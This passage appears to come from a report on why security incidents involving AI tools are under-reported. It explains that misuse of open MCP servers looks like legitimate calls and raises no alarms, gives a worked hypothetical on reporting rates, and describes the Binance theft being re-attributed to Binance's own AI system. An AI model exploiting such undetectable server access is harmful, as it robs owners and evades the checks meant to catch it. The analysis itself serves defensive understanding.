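### Which incidents become known

An incident enters the public record only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and reports it. Misuse of an open MCP server is hard to notice. Wiz points out that a malicious call looks almost the same as a legitimate one, because the server uses its own stored credentials for both. There is therefore no failed login to trigger an alarm. The owner of a forgotten demonstration server is unlikely to look for an intruder and probably has no duty to report one.

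Suppose that in one year there are 1,000 incidents through open public servers and 100 through internal AI tools at large companies. Server owners notice 20% of their incidents and report 10% of those, which makes 20 public reports. Large companies notice 80% of theirs and report 75% of those, which makes 60. Internal tools then account for 75% of the reported incidents but only 9% of all incidents. The reports would greatly understate the share of incidents that involve public servers, although those servers might still account for little of the financial loss.

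The reported cause can also change as an investigation proceeds. On 30 October, before Binance had described the role of its own tool, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported an expert's view that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. A database entry made that day might have recorded that the attacker used AI. By 3 November, Binance had described the AI as one of its own systems. Many smaller companies never publish an investigation, so early guesses about their cases may never be corrected.

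Security companies find many of the remaining cases, and they look hardest for attacks on the products they protect. Their decoys mostly attract automated attacks on every address the attackers can find. An attacker who spends months preparing to rob one company, as the Binance thieves did, has no reason to touch a decoy.
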